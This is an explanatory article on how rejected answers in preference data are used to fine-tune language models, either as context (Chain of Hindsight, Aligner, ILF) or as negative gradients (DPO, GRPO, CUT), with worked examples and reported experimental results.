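# Can a Language Model Learn from Rejected Text? Rejected Answers as Context and as Negative Preferences

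## Two ways to use a rejected answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of the data for this further training consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person, another model or an automatic test has marked one answer as better. The model can learn to imitate the better answer. Researchers have used the worse, rejected answer in two ways. They give it to the model as input while the model learns to write the better answer, or they train the model to be less likely to write the rejected answer. Researchers have not settled whether either method teaches a model more than imitating the better answers alone would, and in particular whether a model can learn from such pairs to write something better than any answer in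 them.

### One post, two summaries

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes an example pair. The prompt is a post from r/loseit, a Reddit forum. Its writer eats pasta several times a week and wants something with fewer calories, but dislikes wholegrain pasta. The writer has found a high-fibre brand with little more than half the calories of ordinary pasta and asks what the catch is. The task is to summarise the post in one or two sentences.

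One model wrote that the poster wants to lose weight without giving up pasta, and asks whether there is a high-fibre kind to eat more of. Another wrote that the poster is cutting back on calories, has found a high-fibre pasta that looks like a good substitute, and asks whether it is bullshit. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the summary about calories, because it does not assume that the poster needs to lose weight. So the calorie summary is the selected text and the weight-loss summary is the rejected text. (Rafailov and colleagues used the pair to compare two finished models, but a training pair has exactly this form.)

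The verdict is arguable, since the forum's name is about losing weight. Human labels are not much more reliable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of such summaries from paid labellers. On a subset of the comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. "Rejected" therefore means that an answer lost one comparison, and the answer may not be bad.

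### Fine-tuning and filtering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything before it. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these:

p(summary | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Such products are tiny. If each token in a forty-token summary has probability one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in a trillion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The summary's log-probability is about −28, and a more likely text has a log-probability closer to zero.

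Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given target texts. It minimizes a loss, −log p(selected | prompt). Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's weights raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as computing the loss only on the response tokens. The model therefore receives the pasta post as input but is not trained to predict it.

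Probabilities sum to one, so when SFT raises the probability of the calorie summary, it must lower the probability of other text, but it gives no control over which text. The weight-loss summary may well become more likely too, since both summaries include the high-fibre pasta and the closing question. Stiennon and colleagues made a related criticism of SFT, that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms.

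Filtering is SFT on answers that a judge has selected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this rejection sampling. The developer chooses prompts, has the model write several answers to each, scores the answers, and fine-tunes on the top ones with the ordinary loss. In his example with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the best answer per prompt leaves five of the twenty answers. The one kept for the last prompt has a score of only 0.6, while an answer to the third prompt with a score of 0.7 is discarded because another answer to that prompt scored 0.9. If the developer instead keeps the five best answers overall, the 0.7 answer stays and the last prompt drops out of the training set.

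The discarded texts influence a filtered model because the selected texts were chosen over them, but no step of training depends on their wording. Once the weight-loss summary is discarded, the training data don't show what was wrong with it, or whether the calorie summary was chosen for its content, length or tone. The two other approaches try to recover this contrast between selected and rejected texts.

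### The rejected text as input

In-context use keeps the SFT loss and changes what stands in front of the selected text:

minimise −log p(selected | prompt, rejected)

The training sequence is the pasta post, then the weight-loss summary with a label marking it as worse, then the calorie summary. Only the tokens of the calorie summary count toward the loss. The post, the label and the rejected text are input.

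The rejected text still affects the weights, because the model computes each token of the calorie summary partly from the tokens of the weight-loss summary, and the gradient changes the weights used in that computation. But the loss has no term that makes the weight-loss summary less likely. If a model trained this way stops assuming that people who count calories want to lose weight, it has learned this from the difference between the two texts. The loss would also fall if the model only learned to repeat the words that appear in both summaries.

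Researchers choose which tokens the loss covers, and their descriptions of that choice can be ambiguous. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, the best-known recipe of this kind, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) train on sequences in which a worse answer follows the word "Bad" and a better one follows "Good". Their formula removes the loss from the feedback words only, which would leave it on both answers, but they describe averaging the loss over the last answer during training. The difference matters because a loss on the worse answer makes the model better at writing it, at least after the word "Bad".

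### Making the rejected text less likely

The other approach starts from a model of how preferences arise. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for ranking from pairwise contests, each answer has a hidden score, here called its reward, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(selected beats rejected) = exp(r_selected) / [exp(r_selected) + exp(r_rejected)] = σ(r_selected − r_rejected)

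where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons alone never fix how good an answer is in absolute terms.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a separate network, a reward model, to fit such scores to their labellers' choices, and then used reinforcement learning to make a summariser score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate network. The derivation is short. Reinforcement learning of this kind seeks the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The best solution has a known form:

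p*(answer | prompt) = p_ref(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but Z depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both summaries of the pasta post and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model under training in place of p*, yields the DPO loss:

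−log σ( β log [p(selected | prompt) / p_ref(selected | prompt)] − β log [p(rejected | prompt) / p_ref(rejected | prompt)] )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward: β times the log of how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The gradient of the loss is

−β × w × [ ∇ log p(selected | prompt) − ∇ log p(rejected | prompt) ], with w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of selected)

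A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the calorie summary up and that of the weight-loss summary down, with equal weight on each. SFT and filtering lack this downward push, called the negative gradient.

The weight w measures how wrong the current ordering is. Suppose the reference model gives the calorie summary a log-probability of −60 and the weight-loss summary −55. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero and w is 0.5. Suppose training then moves the calorie summary to −58 and the weight-loss summary to −61. With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the implicit rewards become +1 and −3, w drops to about 0.018, and the pair almost stops contributing to training. Without this kind of weighting, the loss has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one log-probability and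 lowered the other without the weight, the resulting model repeated the word "when" throughout its summaries of Reddit posts.

The loss is the same if the calorie summary falls to −61 and the weight-loss summary to −64, because the loss depends only on the margin. DPO therefore allows likelihood displacement, in which the selected text becomes less likely. Lambert counts this among the method's core issues.

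Reinforcement learning needs no ready-made pairs. The model writes answers, something scores them, and the update follows the policy gradient, which in its simplest form is the average over sampled answers of

advantage × ∇ log p(answer | prompt)

The advantage is how much better or worse the answer scored than expected. A step along this gradient makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A rejected text is then any answer with a negative advantage.

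"Than expected" needs a baseline. Older methods trained a second network to predict the score. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. It samples a group of them (64 per question in the original work) and computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

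For example, a model might write eight answers to a mathematics problem, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.6. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the original version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the model, and a further penalty keeps it close to a reference model. The formula for the advantage is still in use. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it with right-or-wrong rewards, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps it but drops the penalty.

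With a group of two answers, GRPO is very close to DPO. If the two rewards differ, the formula gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the gap. Ignoring clipping, the penalty and the averaging over each answer's length, the update is the bracketed term from the DPO gradient with a constant in place of w. The practical difference is that GRPO samples new answers from the model being trained, whereas a DPO dataset may be months old and written by another model.

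*DeepSeekMath* puts all these methods into one formula, in which each text's gradient has a coefficient. For SFT, the coefficient is always 1. For filtering, it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For GRPO, it can be any number, positive or negative. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on two benchmarks than filtering that sampled fresh answers throughout training. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the negative gradient, though it may have contributed, because the methods differed in two ways. GRPO penalised poor answers, and it also weighted good answers by a reward model's score, whereas filtering treated all right answers alike.

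### Three claims about what pairs teach

Discussions of these methods often conflate three claims. The first-answer claim is that, after training on pairs, the model writes better summaries from the post alone. The revision claim is that, with the post and the weight-loss summary in its prompt, the model writes a better summary than that one. The extrapolation claim, the most ambitious, is that the model writes better summaries than the best ones in its training pairs. The following sections sort the evidence by claim, since a result that supports one claim supports the others only with further argument.

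Each claim also needs its own comparison. First answers need to be compared with those from filtering on the same selected texts, because filtering may account for the whole gain. A revision has to be better than a fresh answer as well as the draft, because a competent model will often improve on a weak draft by ignoring it. Extrapolation needs to be compared with the best of many attempts by the old model, which may already be better than anything in the pairs.

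In-context training directly trains p(answer | prompt, draft), the distribution that revisions are sampled from, so any improvement in first answers has to transfer from there. DPO and GRPO in their usual form train p(answer | prompt) instead, and any improvement in revision would be a side effect.

Two older results show how easily the claims can be confused. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their larger model's summaries to the human-written references about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. In a sense the model surpassed its training data, as is often said, but the references are not the best texts in that data. Summaries from a model trained only to imitate them were already preferred in 43% of such comparisons, so a judge had many better-than-reference summaries to pick out. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score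 on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a clear gain in first answers. The share of problems for which at least one of several attempts was right did not rise. The paper's explanation is that training made the model favour right answers it could already produce.

Extrapolation is the hard one, perhaps because filtering, DPO and in-context training all reweight what the model could already write. Suppose a model writes two summaries independently, a judge sorts them into selected and rejected, and training fits the data perfectly. Filtering multiplies the probability of each summary by twice its chance of beating a random rival, so one round can at most double it. DPO multiplies it by exp(reward / β) / Z, which can be very large when β is small. In-context training multiplies it by the summary's chance of beating the draft in the prompt, divided by the average summary's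 chance of doing so. Reweighting can still change the model's output a great deal, because a language model gives some small probability to almost any text, and real networks generalise from one prompt to another in ways that this idealisation leaves out.

When the rejected draft is given as context, the gain grows with the draft's quality. If the model's own attempts beat a draft summary only once in a hundred tries, putting that draft in context makes a summary that is sure to beat it a hundred times more likely. This is close to what people hope for from a "direction of improvement". But a draft that good also loses only one in a hundred of its comparisons, so it rarely appears in the training data as a rejected text, and the model would have few pairs from which to learn the largest improvements.

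## The view that training on bad-then-good sequences improves first answers

Filtering removes the rejected texts, and with them the differences that could indicate what the judge objected to. Several explanations could fit the judge's choice in a single pair, such as the two pasta summaries, but thousands of pairs rule some of them out.

Liu and colleagues argue that a language model can learn from this information by reading it. Pretraining has already made the model good at using examples in its prompt, and labels such as "Bad" and "Good" are ordinary English. If that is enough, developers need neither a reward model, which may misjudge answers, nor reinforcement learning, which is hard to tune. They can keep the pretraining loss and change only the training text. Liu and colleagues draw an analogy to people, who learn from detailed comparisons as well as from good examples.

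The argument predicts better first answers, so the lesson has to carry over to prompts without a rejected text.

### How Chain of Hindsight works

Liu and colleagues start with pairs of answers that people have already ranked. For each pair, they pick a random template, such as "a bad summary is: … a better summary is: …", fill in the two summaries, and put the result after the post being summarized. The model learns to predict this sequence token by token. The loss skips the template's own words because training on them would hinder the model's writing later. They also train on batches of ordinary pretraining text, four times as large as the feedback batches, which helps the model keep its general abilities.

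At test time, the model writes its summary from a prompt that contains the post and a positive label such as "Good", but no rejected text. The main experiments therefore test whether training on bad-then-good sequences improves first answers, and they provide little evidence about revision.

Half of the 24 templates that Liu and colleagues print put the good answer before the bad one. The effect of these templates depends on whether the loss covers both answers or only the last, which is ambiguous. Their formula covers both, so that reading is more likely. On that reading, every good-first sequence trains the model to write the selected text after the post and the word "good", before any rejected text appears, which is exactly the test situation. If the loss covers only the last answer, the good-first sequences train the model to write bad answers, and no training step matches the test. Any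 gain would then have to carry over from the bad-first sequences, which would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

The model may also learn to copy the rejected answer, because the two answers in a pair are often nearly the same. In an earlier draft of the paper, Liu and colleagues give the example of a rejected dialogue that is mostly coherent and accurate but lacks a few critical words. To discourage copying, they hide a random share of the earlier tokens from the model during training, between 0 and 15% in the draft and between 0 and 5% in the published version. They report in the draft that this masking significantly improved the generated text. However, even 5% masking hides only two tokens of a forty-token summary, so the model can still copy the other 38.

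### What the raters preferred

The main tests used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Liu and colleagues trained on a combination of three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the dialogues in Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" (HH) set, and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of Reddit posts. They then hired 75 raters to compare Chain of Hindsight with five alternatives, two answers at a time, with ties allowed.

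The first alternative was the model before any of this training. The second was SFT on the selected texts, which amounts to filtering. The third was SFT with quality labels, where each answer appears alone after a label for its quality, so the model learns to write selected texts after a good label and rejected texts after a bad one. The fourth added an unlikelihood penalty, a loss term that grows as the tokens of a rejected text become more probable. The fifth was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

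The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won, and the rest were ties. The figures for summaries are averages over ratings of accuracy, coherence and coverage, and those for dialogue over ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: wins | Summaries: losses | Dialogue: wins | Dialogue: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
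| SFT on selected texts | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| SFT with quality labels | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood penalty | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Chain of Hindsight won every row. Its largest margin was over the model trained with the unlikelihood penalty, but that result is the least informative. Leaving out ties, Chain of Hindsight beat that model in 74% of summary comparisons, the same share as against the untuned model, so the penalty had apparently undone whatever the fine-tuning achieved. Liu and colleagues also conclude that unlikelihood hurts the model's ability to generate text. This is evidence against one crude way of making rejected text less likely, and it doesn't carry over to DPO, which weights each update by how wrong the model's current ordering is.

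Only the comparison with the model trained on quality labels bears on the theory, because that model saw the same rejected texts but never next to the selected ones. Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won 59% of the summary comparisons against this model and 61% against plain SFT. Labels alone therefore reduced its advantage only slightly, leaving most of it to be explained by something else in the training recipe.

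The improvement may come from the rejected text, but it may also come from the wording of the feedback. Chain of Hindsight used varied phrases, and when Liu and colleagues compared it with a version limited to binary labels, raters preferred the varied version 15.1% of the time and the binary one 10.6%, with ties in 74.3% of cases. That 4.5-point margin is small, but the 12.7-point margin over quality labels is not large either, and the win rates come without error bars. Length may also have affected the ratings. Liu and colleagues print summaries of four example posts, and in three cases the Chain of Hindsight summary is longer than the one from untuned GPT-J. For one post, GPT-J wrote only that someone is struggling after a relationship that began when they were 16. The trained model added that the person feels confused about being single and wants tips on flirting and dating. The longer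 summary is better, but training that only encouraged longer summaries might also have produced it.

A simple control could separate these explanations by training on the same sequences with each rejected summary replaced by a rejected summary of another post. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would have come from the labels and the format rather than from the contrast between the two texts. Liu and colleagues report no such control. Until someone runs it, the 59% is best read as an upper limit on what rejected text in the prompt contributed to first answers.

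Other results in the paper fit the theory but test it less closely. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT at small model sizes and better than both SFT and RLHF at larger ones, as one would expect if the method depends on how well a model reads. Training on bad answers also did no visible harm to general ability. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 40.6% across a range of standard language tasks before Chain of Hindsight training and 41.0% after it. In a test with LLaMA, an open model from Meta, raters judged Chain of Hindsight on public preference data to be on a par with Koala, a model fine-tuned on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. SFT and SFT with quality labels, trained on the same public data, did much worse.

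One small experiment did put earlier answers in the prompt. A Chain of Hindsight model and an RLHF model each wrote a summary and were then told twice to write a better one. The Chain of Hindsight model's scores rose on the second and third tries, and the RLHF model's did not. The experiment used ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference, and did not compare the revisions with freshly sampled summaries. Aligner and PIT, two methods that train models to rewrite drafts, are better tests of the revision claim.

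### Drafts that help to write the training data

A developer can also use the rejected text only to produce better targets and then leave it out of the final training. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call their version imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. It has three steps:

1. A model writes a draft, a person writes feedback on it, and a model with the post, the draft and the feedback in its prompt writes several refinements.
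2. A model picks the refinement that best incorporates the feedback.
3. Ordinary SFT trains the original model to write that refinement from the post alone.

After the third step, the model needs neither a draft nor feedback. In the pasta post example, a person would remark that the weight-loss summary assumes too much, a model would write something like the calorie summary, and SFT would train on that new summary with neither the draft nor the remark in the loss. ILF is close to filtering, except that the candidates come from revision instead of fresh sampling.

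Scheurer and colleagues collected feedback on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the drafts and refinements, and the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 itself. They measured how often evaluators preferred a model's summary to a strong human-written one. ILF reached 31.3%, SFT on the human-written summaries 28.9%, and SFT on the unrevised drafts 27.3%, each with an uncertainty of 1.7 points. Training on revised rather than unrevised drafts therefore improved first answers by about four points, with a good deal of uncertainty.

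Revision improved the targets. Evaluators preferred a refinement written with feedback to its draft 63.9% of the time, and 69.1% of the time when the refinement was selected from five. Even when the model received the draft without feedback, they preferred its rewrite 59.4% of the time. A new summary from the same model should beat the draft about half the time, so rewriting did better than starting again. Length may again explain some of the improvement, since the longest refinement beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, more often than refinements selected by any of the model-based methods.

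Feedback helped only models that could use it. In a separate test, models had to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. These models date from 2020 to 2022, so their sizes are a poor guide to what a small model can do now.

The journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), adds a harder case. CodeGen-Mono, a code model with 6.1 billion parameters, tried each of a set of beginners' Python problems thirty times. Chen and colleagues trained only on the problems where all thirty programs failed, so filtering would have had no correct programs to select.

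Annotators chose one failed program for each problem and explained what was wrong and how to fix it. A copy of CodeGen-Mono learned to revise programs from human-written repairs on 44 of the problems. This reviser then produced at least one correct program for 61% of 128 other problems, which gave 78 training examples. SFT on these 78 programs, with only the task description as input, raised the share of test problems the original model solved on the first try from 26% to 36%. Training on human-written repairs gave 33%, and training on the dataset's own solutions gave 22%, lower than before SFT.

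Chen and colleagues explain the order by closeness to the model's own writing. The dataset's solutions include more programs that CodeGen-Mono found very improbable, and imitating those requires larger changes to the weights. The revised programs start from the model's own mistakes and alter them only as far as necessary. On this account a rejected draft is useful because it anchors the target near text the model already writes. That is a real benefit, though a different one from teaching the model what to avoid. (The test set had 100 problems, so the gap between 36% and 33% may not mean much.)

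Most of the new information probably came from the annotators. Before the reviser was trained, it repaired 13.8% of the failed programs within ten tries when given the relevant feedback, and 4.0% when given feedback meant for another program. When InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote both the feedback and the repairs, the final model solved 19% to 25% of the test problems on the first try, no better than without training. ILF is therefore only indirect evidence of what a model can learn from pairs of texts, which come with a label instead of a paragraph of advice.

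### When bad answers become targets

In *Reasons to Reject?* (2023), Xu, Cai and colleagues object to all methods that train on labelled bad answers, because using those answers as targets for maximum likelihood may make the model more likely to write them. The label is supposed to confine the bad behaviour to prompts that request it, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

They compared several methods on LLaMA2-13b, an open model from Meta, and on its chat version. Each training example consisted of an instruction, an answer, and a written judgment of the answer. The method they call Hindsight trains the model to write the answer given the instruction and the judgment. This is SFT with very detailed quality labels, and unlike Chain of Hindsight, it never puts two answers in one sequence. Forward prediction trains the model to write the answer and then the judgment. They tested two versions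 of ILF, one using SFT on the refinement and the other using DPO on the pair of refinement and draft. They also tested their own method, CUT.

For general instructions, the table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. For summaries, it gives a ROUGE score.

| Method | Instructions, base model | Instructions, chat model | Summaries, base model | Summaries, chat model |
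|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.9 | 81.1 | 10.9 | 23.4 |
| Forward prediction | 7.1 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Hindsight | 10.2 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| ILF with SFT | 4.0 | 79.3 | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| ILF with DPO | 3.1 | 83.2 | 10.8 | 28.2 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

The fall from 81.1% to 36.7% is only limited evidence against conditioning on feedback, because the 1,317 training examples for general instructions contained no satisfactory answers. The model was trained to write flawed answers after criticism, but had no examples of what to write after praise. On summaries, where the training data did include good answers, Hindsight raised the chat model's score from 23.4 to 37.5. The result therefore supports a limited form of the objection, that using bad answers as targets can do great damage when the training data has no good ones. The experiment doesn't test Chain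 of Hindsight, which always includes the selected text in the same sequence.

CUT uses the judgment more selectively, to identify the faulty tokens in an answer. It runs the same flawed answer through the model twice, once after the real criticism and once after false praise. It treats the tokens that are much more probable after the criticism as faulty, and applies an unlikelihood penalty to them and ordinary SFT to the rest. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the answer has a lower-case "a" where a capital belongs, and the probability of the "a" rises sharply when the criticism is in the context.

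When Xu and colleagues changed CUT to penalise every token of the flawed answers, training did not converge. A blanket penalty had also failed in the experiments with GPT-J. When they removed the penalty altogether, the scores dropped to exactly those of Hindsight. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the chat model scored 39.0% without the penalty, compared with 52.6% with full CUT and 45.4% with no further training. In these experiments at least, a model that could recognise the faulty words from criticism still needed the penalty to stop writing them.

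CUT also did better than DPO on general instructions in a test with 1,000 prompts from a public dataset, by 37.5 points for the base model and 23.0 points for the chat model. However, DPO received only the rankings, while CUT received new criticisms that GPT-4 had written because the dataset's original judgments mostly praised the answers. So the comparison shows the value of written criticism more than the merits of either loss.

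### Feedback as a condition, on a newer model

The most recent test of this approach avoids the problem of missing good answers. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train what they call a feedback-conditional policy. The model writes answers, a reviewer comments on each, and they use SFT to train the model to produce each answer given its comment followed by the prompt. At test time the developer supplies the comment, for instance that the answer is accurate and clear.

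If training succeeds perfectly, the model's distribution follows from Bayes' rule:

p(answer | prompt, comment) ∝ p_ref(answer | prompt) × p(comment | prompt, answer)

For example, suppose the original model solves a problem 25% of the time, and the reviewer praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 22.5% of all answers are right and praised, and 7.5% are wrong and praised, so a model that writes as if it had earned praise is right 75% of the time. If the reviewer never praised wrong answers, this would rise to 100%. But the model would then be sampling from the original model's right answers, which is also what filtering trains it to do, and the wrong answers would have no influence. They can help only through richer comments, or through the way a real network generalises from one kind of answer to another.

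Luo and colleagues hope that richer comments will let a model extrapolate. A model trained on one answer followed by "correct but verbose" and another followed by "concise but wrong" might write an answer that is both correct and concise, even if the original model almost never did. Similarly, an image generator trained on pictures of bananas and pictures of surfing can draw a banana surfing on the ocean, although no training picture showed one.

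The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. The training data included one right and one wrong answer to each mathematics problem, chosen from eight. Training once on this fixed data with the feedback-conditional method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, while training only on the right answers raised it to 30.4%. On general reasoning, the feedback-conditional model scored 43.5% and the model trained only on right answers scored 44.6%. So with fixed data, the extra information in wrong answers and comments did not make up for the noise they added.

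The model did respond to the comments, so this result was not due to it ignoring them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it got 68.5% right after fully positive feedback and 17.1% after fully negative feedback, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model. Evidently it had learned well what bad answers look like and kept that behaviour separate from its good answers, which answers the worry of Xu and colleagues in this setting. Yet filtering got 69.2% on the same problems without training on any wrong answers, so learning to produce wrong answers on request brought no gain in accuracy over filtering.

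Results improved in a second stage, when the model trained on new answers of its own. It wrote each answer after a positive comment, received a new comment on the answer, and trained on the answer with the new comment placed before it. If an answer meant to earn praise was criticized instead, the model trained on it as an answer that follows criticism. Average accuracy on mathematics rose to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO with scores from the same reviewer. On general reasoning it was 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for GRPO after filtering.

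These results are ties, as the feedback-conditional model was ahead on three of the five mathematics benchmarks and behind on two. Its 38.7% also depends on the training schedule. The method reached that score with four updates per round of new answers, but 35.3% with one. When the desired feedback praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter and shorter ones and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

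A tie with GRPO is still notable, since this method never directly lowers an answer's probability. But the gain of nearly ten points came when the method moved from old answers to new ones, and GRPO also trains on new answers throughout. Luo and colleagues themselves say the essence of reinforcement learning is online interaction, not numerical rewards. The experiment did not test filtering alone with new answers each round, so it doesn't show how much the wrong answers contributed to the final score.

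### Evidence since 2025

There seems to be no published replication of Chain of Hindsight on a model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-J's win rates in human evaluations remain the main direct evidence that putting rejected and selected answers in one sequence improves first answers. GPT-J had no instruction tuning, so a modern chat model may have less to learn from the same pairs, or may make better use of them.

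The closest evidence comes from work on mistakes inside a single solution. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes pretraining on synthetic school mathematics in which some solutions contain a wrong step followed immediately by its correction. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. The latter did not learn to correct mistakes through later fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If this holds for whole answers, brief fine-tuning on bad-then-good sequences may come too late to teach correction.

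A test on newer models supports the same conclusion. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and sudoku. Researchers inserted a wrong step into correct solutions, followed by an announcement of the mistake and then the right step. As in the in-context recipe, the loss excluded the wrong step and covered what came after it. The training failed to elicit self-correction, and neither more elaborate ways of placing the errors nor a heavier loss on the announcement and correction helped. The models were small and the errors artificial, so a larger model that trains on its own rejected answers might still do better.

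## The view that pairs can train a model to rewrite its drafts

Chain of Hindsight includes a rejected text in the model's context during training and leaves it out at test time. A developer can instead keep a draft in the prompt when people use the model, so that the model always corrects a draft. This may be easier than writing a good answer from scratch. To summarise the pasta post, a model has to find the main points, leave out the rest and fit them into a sentence or two. The weight-loss summary already does most of this, so a model with that summary in its prompt only needs to remove the assumption about the poster's motives.

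Pairs look like good data for training a model to rewrite its drafts. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* that a dataset of texts by imperfect models is unlikely to contain the best possible answer to a prompt, so no model can learn that answer by imitation. But every pair contains a worse answer and a better one, and the rules that distinguish them may apply to new drafts. They also point out that a model writing token by token builds on its own early mistakes, and a second pass gives it a chance to correct them.

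Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* that pairs contain the labellers' standards, so no one has to write them down. Developers can instead prompt a model to improve its own answer, but then someone has to spell out what "better" means. When Wang and colleagues asked a model only to be more helpful, it added details, some of them off topic.

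A reviser also has advantages unrelated to reading the draft. It uses a second round of computation, and it often gets extra training or learns from a stronger model's text. To separate these effects from the effect of the draft, researchers could give the same computation to a model that sees no draft, and give the reviser an unrelated draft or none.

### Aligner

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, train a separate reviser with 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters. Another model, which they call the upstream model, writes the draft, and Aligner rewrites it. The upstream model stays unchanged, so the method also works for models whose weights are secret. The loss is the in-context loss with a correction as its target:

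minimise −log p(correction | prompt, draft)

Open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families wrote the training drafts in answer to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the drafts to be more helpful, harmless and honest, which produced 50,000 examples. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were instructed to make as few changes as possible. If a draft was already good enough, it was used unchanged as the target.

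Aligner's main training pairs differ from ordinary preference pairs. Two models wrote the two pasta summaries independently, so the summaries differ in many ways unrelated to quality. An editor who works from the draft keeps what is good in it, so the remaining differences are mostly the correction itself. That should make the correction easier to learn, but it also means that these pairs contain more information than a label on two existing texts.

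Training begins with a warm-up on part of the data, in which the target is the draft itself, so Aligner learns to copy. Aligner then trains on the corrections. Ji and colleagues call this stage residual correction, after residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to its input. Liu and colleagues hid tokens to discourage copying, but Aligner copies by default and has to learn only where to change the draft. The warm-up improved the final results, although Ji and colleagues found it hard to determine how much warm-up is best.

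They also give a mathematical justification. The chance that the upstream model and the reviser together produce a certain correction is a sum over all possible drafts, and such a sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Therefore

−log p(correction | prompt) ≤ −log p(correction | prompt, draft) − log p(draft | prompt)

The left side is the ordinary SFT loss for the combined system. The last term doesn't depend on the reviser, so training the reviser lowers an upper bound on that loss. But the bound can be far above the true loss, because any particular draft is very improbable, which makes the last term large. The inequality also holds for a reviser that ignores the draft, so it gives no reason to expect the draft to help.

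### How much Aligner improved other models' answers

Ji and colleagues used Aligner to correct answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 and human raters compared each correction with its draft, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, the average gain in harmlessness was 23.8 points. The average gain in helpfulness was 68.9 points for emotional conversations and dialogue summaries, and 21.9 points for two sets of safety-related questions.

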